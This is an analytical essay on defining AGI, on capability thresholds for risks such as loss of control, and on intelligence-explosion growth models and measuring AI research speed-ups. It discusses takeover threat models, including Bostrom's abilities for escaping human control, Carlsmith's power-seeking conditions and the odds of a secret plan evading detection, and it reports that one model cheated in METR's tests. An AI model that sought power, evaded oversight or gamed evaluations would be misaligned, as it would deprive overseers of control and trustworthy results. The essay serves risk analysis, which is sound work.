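Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is still a single overall target. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) object to any such target. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they argue that the term makes researchers seem to agree when they don't, and makes choices about values look technical. They recommend more specific goals, chosen by a wider group of people. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance expert at the University of Sydney, made a similar point to Information Age about OpenAI's definition. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so a measure based on it gives little weight to care or ethical judgment.

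Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" not long before his company used it to launch a product. His criticism is fair to the word on its own, but less so to a definition that names a test and a human comparison, because someone can then show that a claim is false. For example, if OpenAI published a GDPval score for Astra, readers could at least check whether professionals in 44 occupations preferred its work to their colleagues'.

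## Which capabilities are enough for which risk

Someone worried about a particular harm can ask which abilities it requires without settling whether a system is AGI. An ability is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome can't happen without it, and *sufficient* if a system with that ability can bring about the outcome whatever else it lacks. For example, playing chess better than the world champion was sufficient for computers to end human supremacy at the game.

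An ability can be enough to make a harm possible without making it happen, because the outcome usually also depends on what people do.

### Why Toner would drop the term "AGI"

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that the term "AGI" now makes it harder to think about such questions. She accepts that it was useful in the early 2000s, when each AI system did one thing, such as filtering spam, and "general" pointed towards something very different. If AI had since progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met every definition of AGI at about the same time.

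AI's abilities are jagged, meaning that a system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find easier. It can therefore meet one definition of AGI long before it meets another. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and thinks today's best systems are inside it. Three people may believe they are discussing the same thing when one means a 2025 chatbot with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third means a machine that works exactly like a brain, consciousness included.

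People often say that everything will change once AGI arrives. Toner wants them to name the milestone that they expect to cause the change, and suggests four:

| Milestone | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | It could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements in which AI builds better AI |
| AI as adaptable as people | It could cause massive, permanent job loss |
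| Self-sufficient AI | It would no longer need people, and could dispense with them |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral concern | People should treat it very differently |

She recommends that people who only mean AI will get much better say so, or use "superintelligence" for AI far smarter than people in most or all ways. She admits that this word is vague too, but thinks it still describes something far enough from present systems to be useful. That may change, because AI has now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

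Toner's milestones are much easier to discuss than AGI, but some aren't necessary for the outcomes they are paired with. For instance, a collection of specialised systems could eliminate many jobs even if none of them was as adaptable as a person.

### Automating science

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had earlier proposed a milestone based on research. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he calls it PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and defines it as AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He writes that something narrower than AGI "would be plenty" to make this century the most important in history.

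PASTA could be a single system or many. Some AIs might write papers or design experiments, others might check the papers for errors, and "manager" AIs might assign the work. Karnofsky expects these systems to emerge as separate products, each with its own customers, until some combination of them can do all the research work that used to require a person.

He thinks this would be enough because the number of human minds limits how fast new ideas appear. Developers could copy PASTA systems, which could look for cheaper ways to make more of themselves. Automating all of the work matters because if people still have to do a tenth of it at the same speed as before, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest.

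PASTA covers fewer tasks than most definitions of AGI, but it isn't obviously much easier to build, because researchers read, plan, argue, manage other people and work out why equipment has failed. The definition also doesn't specify how much faster science has to become. A 10% speed-up would count, though only something like a hundredfold speed-up would clearly transform a century.

PASTA is not sufficient for a catastrophe either. Karnofsky says it could lead to one if the systems developed dangerous objectives of their own during training, or if people misused the weapons and other technologies the systems invented.

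### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further in separating what AI can do overall from the properties of any one system. He described advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but each job ends when the text is finished, so the system needs no goals for the future of the world.

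AI services become comprehensive when they include developing new services on request. Customers could then get any task done, even if no single system could do every task. Drexler says the "C" in "comprehensive AI services" is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. He also separates learning from competence, since a developer can train a system on the pooled experience of thousands of copies, then release a version that does its job without learning anything more.

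If Drexler is right, general ability doesn't by itself create a risk of losing control. He still expects "ample risks". Comprehensive services could help people with bad intentions, make products more addictive or build dangerous agents on request. Interacting services might also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. In one of his examples, someone gives a system access to the internet and tells it to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

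Drexler's model gives less reason to expect that developers will stop at bounded services. He thought that general agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond what services could provide, and found it implausible that training one undivided system would be the best way to develop both witty conversation and skilful driving. Leading developers have since built general models anyway. GPT-6 Astra does office work, programming and advanced mathematics with one model, and OpenAI tests it as an agent. A company can still give such a model one limited task at a time, but it has to choose to do so.

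### Abilities that give power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom started from a more extreme outcome, an AI taking control of the world. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he listed six abilities that would help it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them:

| Ability | What it would be for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
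| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Getting support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

An AI might not need all six at the start. If it were good enough at AI research, it could give itself the social skills it lacked. One narrow ability might then be sufficient, if AI research can speed itself up far enough.

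Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Drexler points out that at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time, and that an AI with enormous abilities has no superpower if its rivals are equally able. A model that could break into any computer in use in 2014 might be harmless if other AI systems had already repaired the flaws it exploits. Testing a model by itself therefore can't show whether it has a superpower, because that also depends on everyone else's defences.

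The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom had compared a future AI's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't control what happens to mice. This is a good objection to inferring power from intelligence in general. It has less force against the list, since an AI that can steal money or win supporters already has some power.

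Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reduced the requirements to three:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as research, engineering, political strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
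- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if it gained or kept power over people.

The go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but it isn't aware of the wider world because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as planning unless it uses the plan to pursue an objective. A system that has planning, awareness and advanced capability could work out that more computing power would help it, or that it can't finish its task if someone turns it off. Planning and awareness give the system a reason to seek power, which is dangerous when its capability is advanced.

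Joe Carlsmith says his capability threshold doesn't require AGI or human-level AI. He deliberately set it low enough to include some systems that aren't very threatening. He had never heard of a good threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for the risk, and doubted that one exists.

In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that such systems would become feasible by 2070, and about a 5% chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then. Those figures imply a chance of only about 8% even if the systems were certain to be feasible, because catastrophe also depends on whether people build and deploy them, whether they seek power, and whether anyone stops them. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe to more than 10%.

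His three conditions leave out harm that people deliberately cause with AI. A terrorist needs good answers from an AI system, and the system could give them without having plans or objectives of its own.

### An AI population that could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argued for clearer milestones in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. The policy writer Dean Ball had recently claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't think the argument was worth having. People interpret phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" in very different ways without noticing.

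She proposed a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as the milestone. It consists of AI systems together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

This would be very demanding. The AIs would first have to keep the electricity on and repair their data centers. They could run more copies of themselves by writing more efficient software, but eventually they would need to mine quartz, manufacture silicon wafers, turn them into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods they would have to replace scarce materials, invent technologies and protect themselves from events such as geomagnetic storms.

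Someone also has to put the AIs and robots to work throughout the supply chain, since ability alone isn't enough. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage because anyone who disagrees with her about whether it will be met has a real disagreement about the future. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate within a couple of years of being able to. She thinks such a population of AIs and robots might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

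She chose the milestone because it is connected to extinction. AIs that killed everyone before they could survive without people would also destroy themselves. But only AIs that plan to survive would need to be self-sufficient first. A system that didn't consider its own future, or that people had built as a weapon, could kill everyone and then stop working.

Self-sufficiency isn't necessary for a takeover either, as Cotra acknowledges. AIs could control the world while people still did essential physical work for them, or could persuade or force people to build what they lacked. She considered a more direct milestone, the point at which AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, but found it more confusing because it is unclear what counts as a takeover. She warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before introducing safeguards.

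### Five outcomes and what they need

These proposals concern very large changes. For more immediate risks, it helps to separate four things that "general" and "capable" often blur together. *Breadth* is the range of tasks a system can do, *autonomy* is how far it can work without supervision, *reliability* is how often it succeeds, and *depth* is how skilled it is in a particular field. Different outcomes depend on different ones:

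| Outcome | Matters most | Also important | Can be weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI progress | Depth in AI research | Autonomy | Breadth outside AI research |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Autonomy | Depth in computer security | Reliability |
| Help with biological weapons | Depth in biology | Reliability, if the user is a beginner | Autonomy |
| Mass job loss | Reliability | Breadth, perhaps spread over many systems | Depth beyond a typical worker's |
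| Loss of human control | Autonomy | Depth in tasks that give power | Breadth |

**Faster AI progress.** A system could speed up AI research even if it could do nothing else. OpenAI's agents already finish many research tasks of a few hours without help, although METR found models much weaker at designing useful tests of AI systems. The agents can still save time while people decide what is worth testing. To replace the researchers, they would need good judgment about that too.

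**Large-scale cyberattacks.** Skilled attackers already exist, but their time is limited. Suppose an attack works on 2% of the organisations it targets, and each attempt takes a specialist an hour. Attacking 10,000 organisations would succeed about 200 times but take one specialist about five years of full-time work. If an AI system could make the attempts alone at the same speed, 500 copies would finish in less than a day. Depth would matter more if an ordinary self-spreading program could carry out the attacks using a single flaw in widely used software.

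An attacker who can easily retry may tolerate a failure rate that would get an employee dismissed. GPT-6 Astra's failures on coding and computer-use tests are therefore little reassurance, and those tests cover ordinary work rather than attacks. Risk assessments should measure how often a model succeeds over many attempts as well as on the first.

**Help with biological weapons.** The person supplies the goal and can do the physical work, so a system that only answers questions could add to the risk if it provides something the person lacks. Deep knowledge of one field may be enough if the person lacks expertise, but better answers may help much less if they lack practical laboratory skill or materials. Reliability matters most for beginners, who can't tell a correct answer from a mistake stated confidently. Experts can recognise bad guesses, so Astra's tendency to guess when it doesn't know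 a fact gives little protection against them.

**Mass job loss.** An employer has to count the time people spend checking and redoing an AI system's work. Take a task that a worker does in an hour:

| Time to check the AI's work | Share of tasks redone | Average human time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20% | 27 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 50% | 45 minutes |
| 50 minutes | 20% | 62 minutes |

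In the last row, the employer would do better without the AI. Reliability therefore matters most where work is slow to check. OpenAI's internal agents reached 80% reliability only on research tasks of about 12 minutes, which suggests that in 2026 many longer jobs still needed a person. Even a large saving in time might not reduce employment if it made the product cheaper and customers bought more of it.

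Adaptability affects how long job losses last. When machines replaced workers in the past, people could learn jobs that the machines couldn't do. An AI as adaptable as people could learn the new jobs too, which is why Toner connects that milestone with permanent job loss.

**Loss of human control.** Losing control of a system means that it keeps pursuing some objective while people try to stop it. This requires autonomy, including the planning and strategic awareness in Carlsmith's definition, but not the ability to do most human jobs. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, it pursued success in a way its evaluators hadn't intended, though this is far from seeking power.

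An AI's unreliability gives some protection. If a secret plan has 100 steps and the AI has a 99% chance of avoiding detection at each one, it gets through all of them only 37% of the time. The protection is weaker if many copies can try, or if people discover a failed attempt and do nothing about it.

### Whether the dangerous abilities come separately

All of this assumes that AI can acquire dangerous abilities one at a time. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the most dangerous ones to arrive together. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he revisits an old scenario in which a small team uses little computing power to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. He thinks intelligence has a "simple(ish) core". He guesses that once developers have found it and built something roughly like AGI, reaching superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years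 of further research. By his account, *AI 2027* forecasts millions of person-years for the same step.

If Byrnes is right, tests of separate skills could be falsely reassuring, because the new kind of system might score badly on all of them until shortly before it could do everything. But a simple core could still take a long time to develop. Someone could explain the main ideas behind today's language models in about 30 pages, yet researchers took many years to make the models as capable as they are.

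A related view distinguishes real general intelligence from approximations to it. On this view, people have a general method for working out unfamiliar things, which they could in principle apply to anything. An approximation might do very well in some fields and very badly in others, and might never develop a new field without human help. If so, several of the outcomes above could be impossible until AI has the general method, however well it does on familiar tasks.

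One way to look for the difference would be to remove a whole field, such as complexity theory, from a model's training data, then give the model the problems that led people to invent the field. A model that recreated the field would have done more than repeat what it had read. But the result could be hard to interpret. A model that has read almost everything might succeed by combining two known ideas that no single person had brought together. If the test required a much bigger leap, most people would fail it too, although on this view they have general intelligence.

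An approximation of general intelligence might do as much harm as general intelligence itself. An AI that couldn't keep a civilisation running for a million years could still carry out a plan that killed everyone this century. It might also be good enough at AI research to build the system that its designers couldn't.

How much the objection matters therefore depends on the outcome. Helping an attacker, replacing workers and speeding up parts of AI research mostly involve applying known methods, so AI can do harm or save labour without inventing a new field. The objection is much more plausible for Cotra's self-sufficient population, which would have to solve new problems without anyone left to consult.

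## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and people would be "left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), quotes the passage and then works out the mathematics of such a process.

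Good's machine excels at everything, but his argument relies only on its ability to design better machines. A system that designed AI systems better than people do could start the same process of repeated improvement even if it were bad at law and poetry. Whether that process would accelerate depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before.

### Naam's calculation

In two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross, Ramez Naam argued that each improvement would be too hard for AI research to keep speeding itself up. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind of intelligence level *N* grows as *N*², and a team of level 1 builds an AI of level 2. The AI can do twice as much design work as the team, but twice the work yields only √2 times the intelligence. Naam concluded that the AI could design a successor of level 1.41, about 70% of its own level.

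Gwern replies that this can't be right, because the AI could easily produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself. The calculation also leaves out that the team has already designed a mind of level 2, so a designer twice as capable should reach √2 times that level, or 2.83.

Naam's second post starts from a designer of level 1 that can create one of level 2. If every designer gets the same time and equipment, the *N*² rule gives levels of 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, which approach 4 but never reach it. Naam reported that growth levelled off under almost any assumption that made difficulty rise faster than intelligence.

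Gwern's main objection is that this holds the resources fixed. If the resources double with each new design, the same rule gives levels of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Growth also doesn't have to continue forever to matter, since a machine stuck just below level 4 would still be nearly four times as good at AI research as the team that started the process.

*The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014) compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from several quantities that nobody knows precisely. Researchers have since tried to measure some of the equivalent quantities for AI.

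### A growth model for AI research

Economists have a standard way to compare how fast research effort grows with how fast ideas get harder to find. Forecasters now apply it to AI, measuring progress by *software efficiency*, the amount of AI work a given amount of computing power can do. The *returns to research*, written *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

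Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last one did. With 2^(1/*r*) times the work and twice the workforce, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

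| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 256 years | About 510 years |
| 1 | The same length | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2 | About 71% as long | About 8 days | About 20 months |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Naam's *N*² rule corresponds to an *r* of 0.5, because four times the effort gives twice the level. Even then, efficiency keeps rising by the same amount each year, unlike in Naam's model, which leveled off. The difference arises because each generation of AI researchers builds on earlier work instead of starting again.

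Even with an *r* below 1, progress could be fast for a while. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and full automation suddenly makes the research workforce ten times as large. The first doubling takes 0.6 months instead of six, and the next three take 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 months. These four doublings take nine months in total, compared with two years at the old pace. The fifth takes 9.6 months, so research is then slower than it was with people.

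The model applies in full only when AI systems do all the research. People still do part of it, although AI already speeds up the work at Anthropic, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* in 2025 from historical data on three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1. Each doubling would take about three times as long as the last if *r* were 0.38, and about 62% as long if it were 3.21.

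Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate if the central estimates were right. They write *r* as λ/β, where λ describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 76% as long as the last (2^(β − λ)). Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, research would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

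This result depends heavily on λ. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of their work. An average of 1.40 implies instead that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress. With λ set to 1 and the same *r* of about 1.39, the simpler formula above makes each doubling take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and progress wouldn't accelerate. A new fit to the data with λ fixed at 1 would probably change β as well, so 0.99 isn't a better estimate of *r*, but it shows that the present estimate is weak evidence about whether progress would accelerate.

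Chan and colleagues list several other reasons for doubt:

- Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a subfield. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and it can bias *r* in either direction.
- The data measure how much less computing power it takes to *train* a model of a given ability. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how much it takes to *use* a model, and returns to research may differ between the two.
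- Computing power grew quickly over the same period, so some gains credited to software may really have come from larger computers. This would make the estimates too high.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and the tools that people build around models. This would make them too low.

The model may also be inaccurate at the growth rates it predicts. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would mean at least double-digit growth.

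Forecasters therefore treat *r* as one uncertain input among several. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden combine *r* with three others: how much full automation initially speeds up research, how far software is from its limits, and how quickly returns fall as more researchers work in parallel.

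### Whether more researchers can make up for fixed computing power

The main objection to the model is that AI researchers need computers to test their ideas by training models, as well as to think. A larger workforce doesn't increase the number of computers.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 2 million to 200 million AI researchers. The company can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. If 2 million AIs replaced 2,000 people and shared the same computers, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

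How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm with ten cars gains nothing from hiring a hundred more drivers for the same shift, so its σ is close to zero. A farmer who can harvest with either machines or workers has a high σ. The next table uses a standard economic formula that weights labour and computing power equally, and shows what happens to research output when computing power stays the same.

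| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | About 30 times | About 250,000 times |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers can't do more than double the output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI research and got opposite results from two models. In the first, labour easily replaces computing power, so research could accelerate on existing computers. In the second, which allows for experiments that must grow with the largest training runs, σ is close to zero. They warn that they had limited data on research computing and wages.

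Better algorithms don't automatically remove the second model's limit. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten experiments, each a tenth the size of its largest training run. If a new algorithm makes all training twice as efficient, the largest run produces a model that would once have needed twice the computing power. An experiment a tenth the size of that run needs as much computing power as before, so the company can still run only ten.

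The dispute is therefore largely about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. But some ideas work only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical algorithm that improves efficiency by 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. A company that couldn't expand its training runs would miss most of the gain from such algorithms and might not discover them.

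Such algorithms also inflate estimates of past software progress, because larger computers made part of each gain possible. Davidson thinks the inflation is small if companies measure their progress every few months, since training runs don't grow much in that time. He is guessing about what companies do, and he asks them to publish the data needed to test this.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing power drives algorithmic progress. The model rules out an explosion from software alone by assumption, so it isn't further evidence that one is impossible.

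People could be a bottleneck too. If they still do a tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, however cheap the AI systems are to run. If the systems learned to do half of that work, the limit would rise to twentyfold. Better technology lets a given amount of computing power do more research, and it also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models these two effects separately. An *r* estimated from efficiency alone leaves out the second effect, so it can't show how soon the human bottleneck would disappear.

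Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead practise on problems where a computer checks their answers. Much of AI research allows similar practice, because a model can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster.

### Where recent progress came from

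Automating AI research would achieve little if AI improved only because companies bought more computers. Several studies have tried to measure how much of the improvement comes from better software.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on a common scale of ability, much like the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares their abilities with the computing power used to train them. It finds that each year developers need about one-sixth as much training computation as the year before to reach the same level of ability.

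Other estimates range from half to ten times that rate. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues (2024) found a threefold reduction each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold reductions each year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training computation | Efficiency doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
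| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models | About 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | The cheapest models to reach each level, 2023–2025, including later training | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

Some of the difference comes from what each study measures. MIRI's figure is for catching up with a level that another model may already have reached, which is often easier than reaching it first. An intelligence explosion would have to reach levels that no model has reached before, so the sixfold figure is more relevant.

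Calculating *r* from any of these rates also requires a measure of research effort. A sixfold yearly gain is about 2.6 doublings. If cumulative research effort doubled twice in the same year, *r* would be about 1.3, and automated research would accelerate. If effort doubled three times, *r* would be about 0.86, and automated research would slow down.

The gains also came partly from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of published methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Some of the data gains came from better ways of selecting and cleaning text, which AI systems could take over, and some came from collecting more text, which they can't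 keep doing indefinitely.

If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. This is far below the sixfold estimate, possibly because Patel and Han's experiments were small and covered only initial training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* supports the first explanation. Developers replaced an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer around 2017 and 2018, and the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so small experiments would understate it. If one invention accounts for so much of the progress, past averages are a weak guide to how often AI researchers would find another.

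Anthropic, a leading AI company, has released some internal evidence. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate how much computing power it takes to train its models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) showing that Anthropic's models have become better at predicting text over time.

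McCandlish's figure suggests that a company can reach the frontier with smaller training runs than outsiders assumed. But developers may need to run thousands of experiments to learn how to make the final training run that small. The figure therefore doesn't show that software could improve as quickly if the computing power available for experiments stopped growing.

### How far an acceleration could go

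Even if *r* is above 1 today, it can't stay there forever, because software will eventually approach the limits set by physics and mathematics. The amount of progress in an explosion depends on how much software can improve before then.

Suppose *r* is 2, the first doubling takes six months, and software can become at most 1,024 times as efficient. The ten doublings take about 20 months, compared with five years at the original pace, so the explosion brings progress forward by a little over three years and then stops. If software could instead become a billion times as efficient, another 20 doublings would take less than three weeks in the model.

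That last result isn't believable, because each round of improvement takes time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time* and shows that the curve can reach infinity at a definite date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every round doubles efficiency but takes at least a month, then with an *r* of 2, progress speeds up for about 18 months and then holds steady at one doubling a month. At that rate, efficiency multiplies by 4,096 every year.

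Some rounds of improvement are much shorter than others. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the initial training takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades. Ord expects the quick kinds of improvement to run out soon without progress on the slow ones. Companies could also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one each time, but nobody knows how much improvement that would allow.

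An intelligence explosion might end far short of perfect intelligence. Ord lists several places where progress might stop. The best possible neural network might be far less capable than the best possible AI of another kind, and the best silicon chip might be far worse than the best computer physics permits. The available data might lack what a system needs to learn some skills. Progress might even stall before reaching any of these limits because of some weakness in the first system.

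Measuring *r* for a few years also wouldn't show where progress will end. Ord points out that returns over any limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, since they may rise or fall later. He suggests that regulators could get a more direct warning by requiring companies to report how long each round of improvement takes.

Progress could be dangerous long before it reached a limit, even if it didn't accelerate. Ord gives the example of research that runs steadily at ten times the human pace, so that each year brings a decade's worth of progress. Safety researchers, companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new ability, unless AI sped up their work as well.

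Great ability at AI research might therefore be enough for very fast progress in AI, but that progress wouldn't necessarily make AI better at everything. The growth model measures efficiency, and a system that needs a thousandth of the computing power may still be unable to do some tasks at all. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Where no such check exists, he thinks performance might level off even with unlimited computing power.

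## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

People still do part of AI research. Four kinds of measurement can help show how much AI already contributes, though the easiest to get are the weakest evidence.

| Measure | What a high figure shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | A model can do certain research tasks | Whether those tasks take up much of a researcher's time |
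| Task length at a stated reliability | A model can finish long tasks without help | Work that a computer can't check |
| Staff output | People produce more with AI | Whether the extra output is useful |
| Pace of progress | Models are improving faster than before | Whether AI is the cause |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes a benchmark the company runs on every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of tests confirms. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean Anthropic can train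 its real models 52 times as fast.

Outside evaluators often have to rely on evidence of this kind. When METR (2026) assessed the research ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Such evidence can show that a model can help with research, but not how much faster the research goes.

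### Why a tenfold speed-up can become a twofold one

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster. Those 60 days shrink to six, but the other 40 don't change, so the project takes 46 days and goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 40 days, a speedup of only 2.5 times. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that becomes ten times faster | Speed-up of the whole project |
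|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times |

Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck in its own work once Claude was writing much more code.

### The developers who slowed down

The most careful early measurement of staff output found that AI made people slower. METR (2025) ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on. If developers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mainly on easy tasks, making it look more helpful than it is.

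The developers took about 20% longer with AI, but they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, so it is now out of date. It was also hard to repeat. In the follow-up study that METR (2026) described in February, 30% to 50% of developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and its estimate of the speedup was probably too low. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) concluded that newer models probably speed developers up and that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

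The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust surveys. People can also report a real gain in speed that is worth little. Someone who uses AI to draw ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but may have needed only one. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more valuable their work became.

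### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's June account relies mainly on measures of staff output. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

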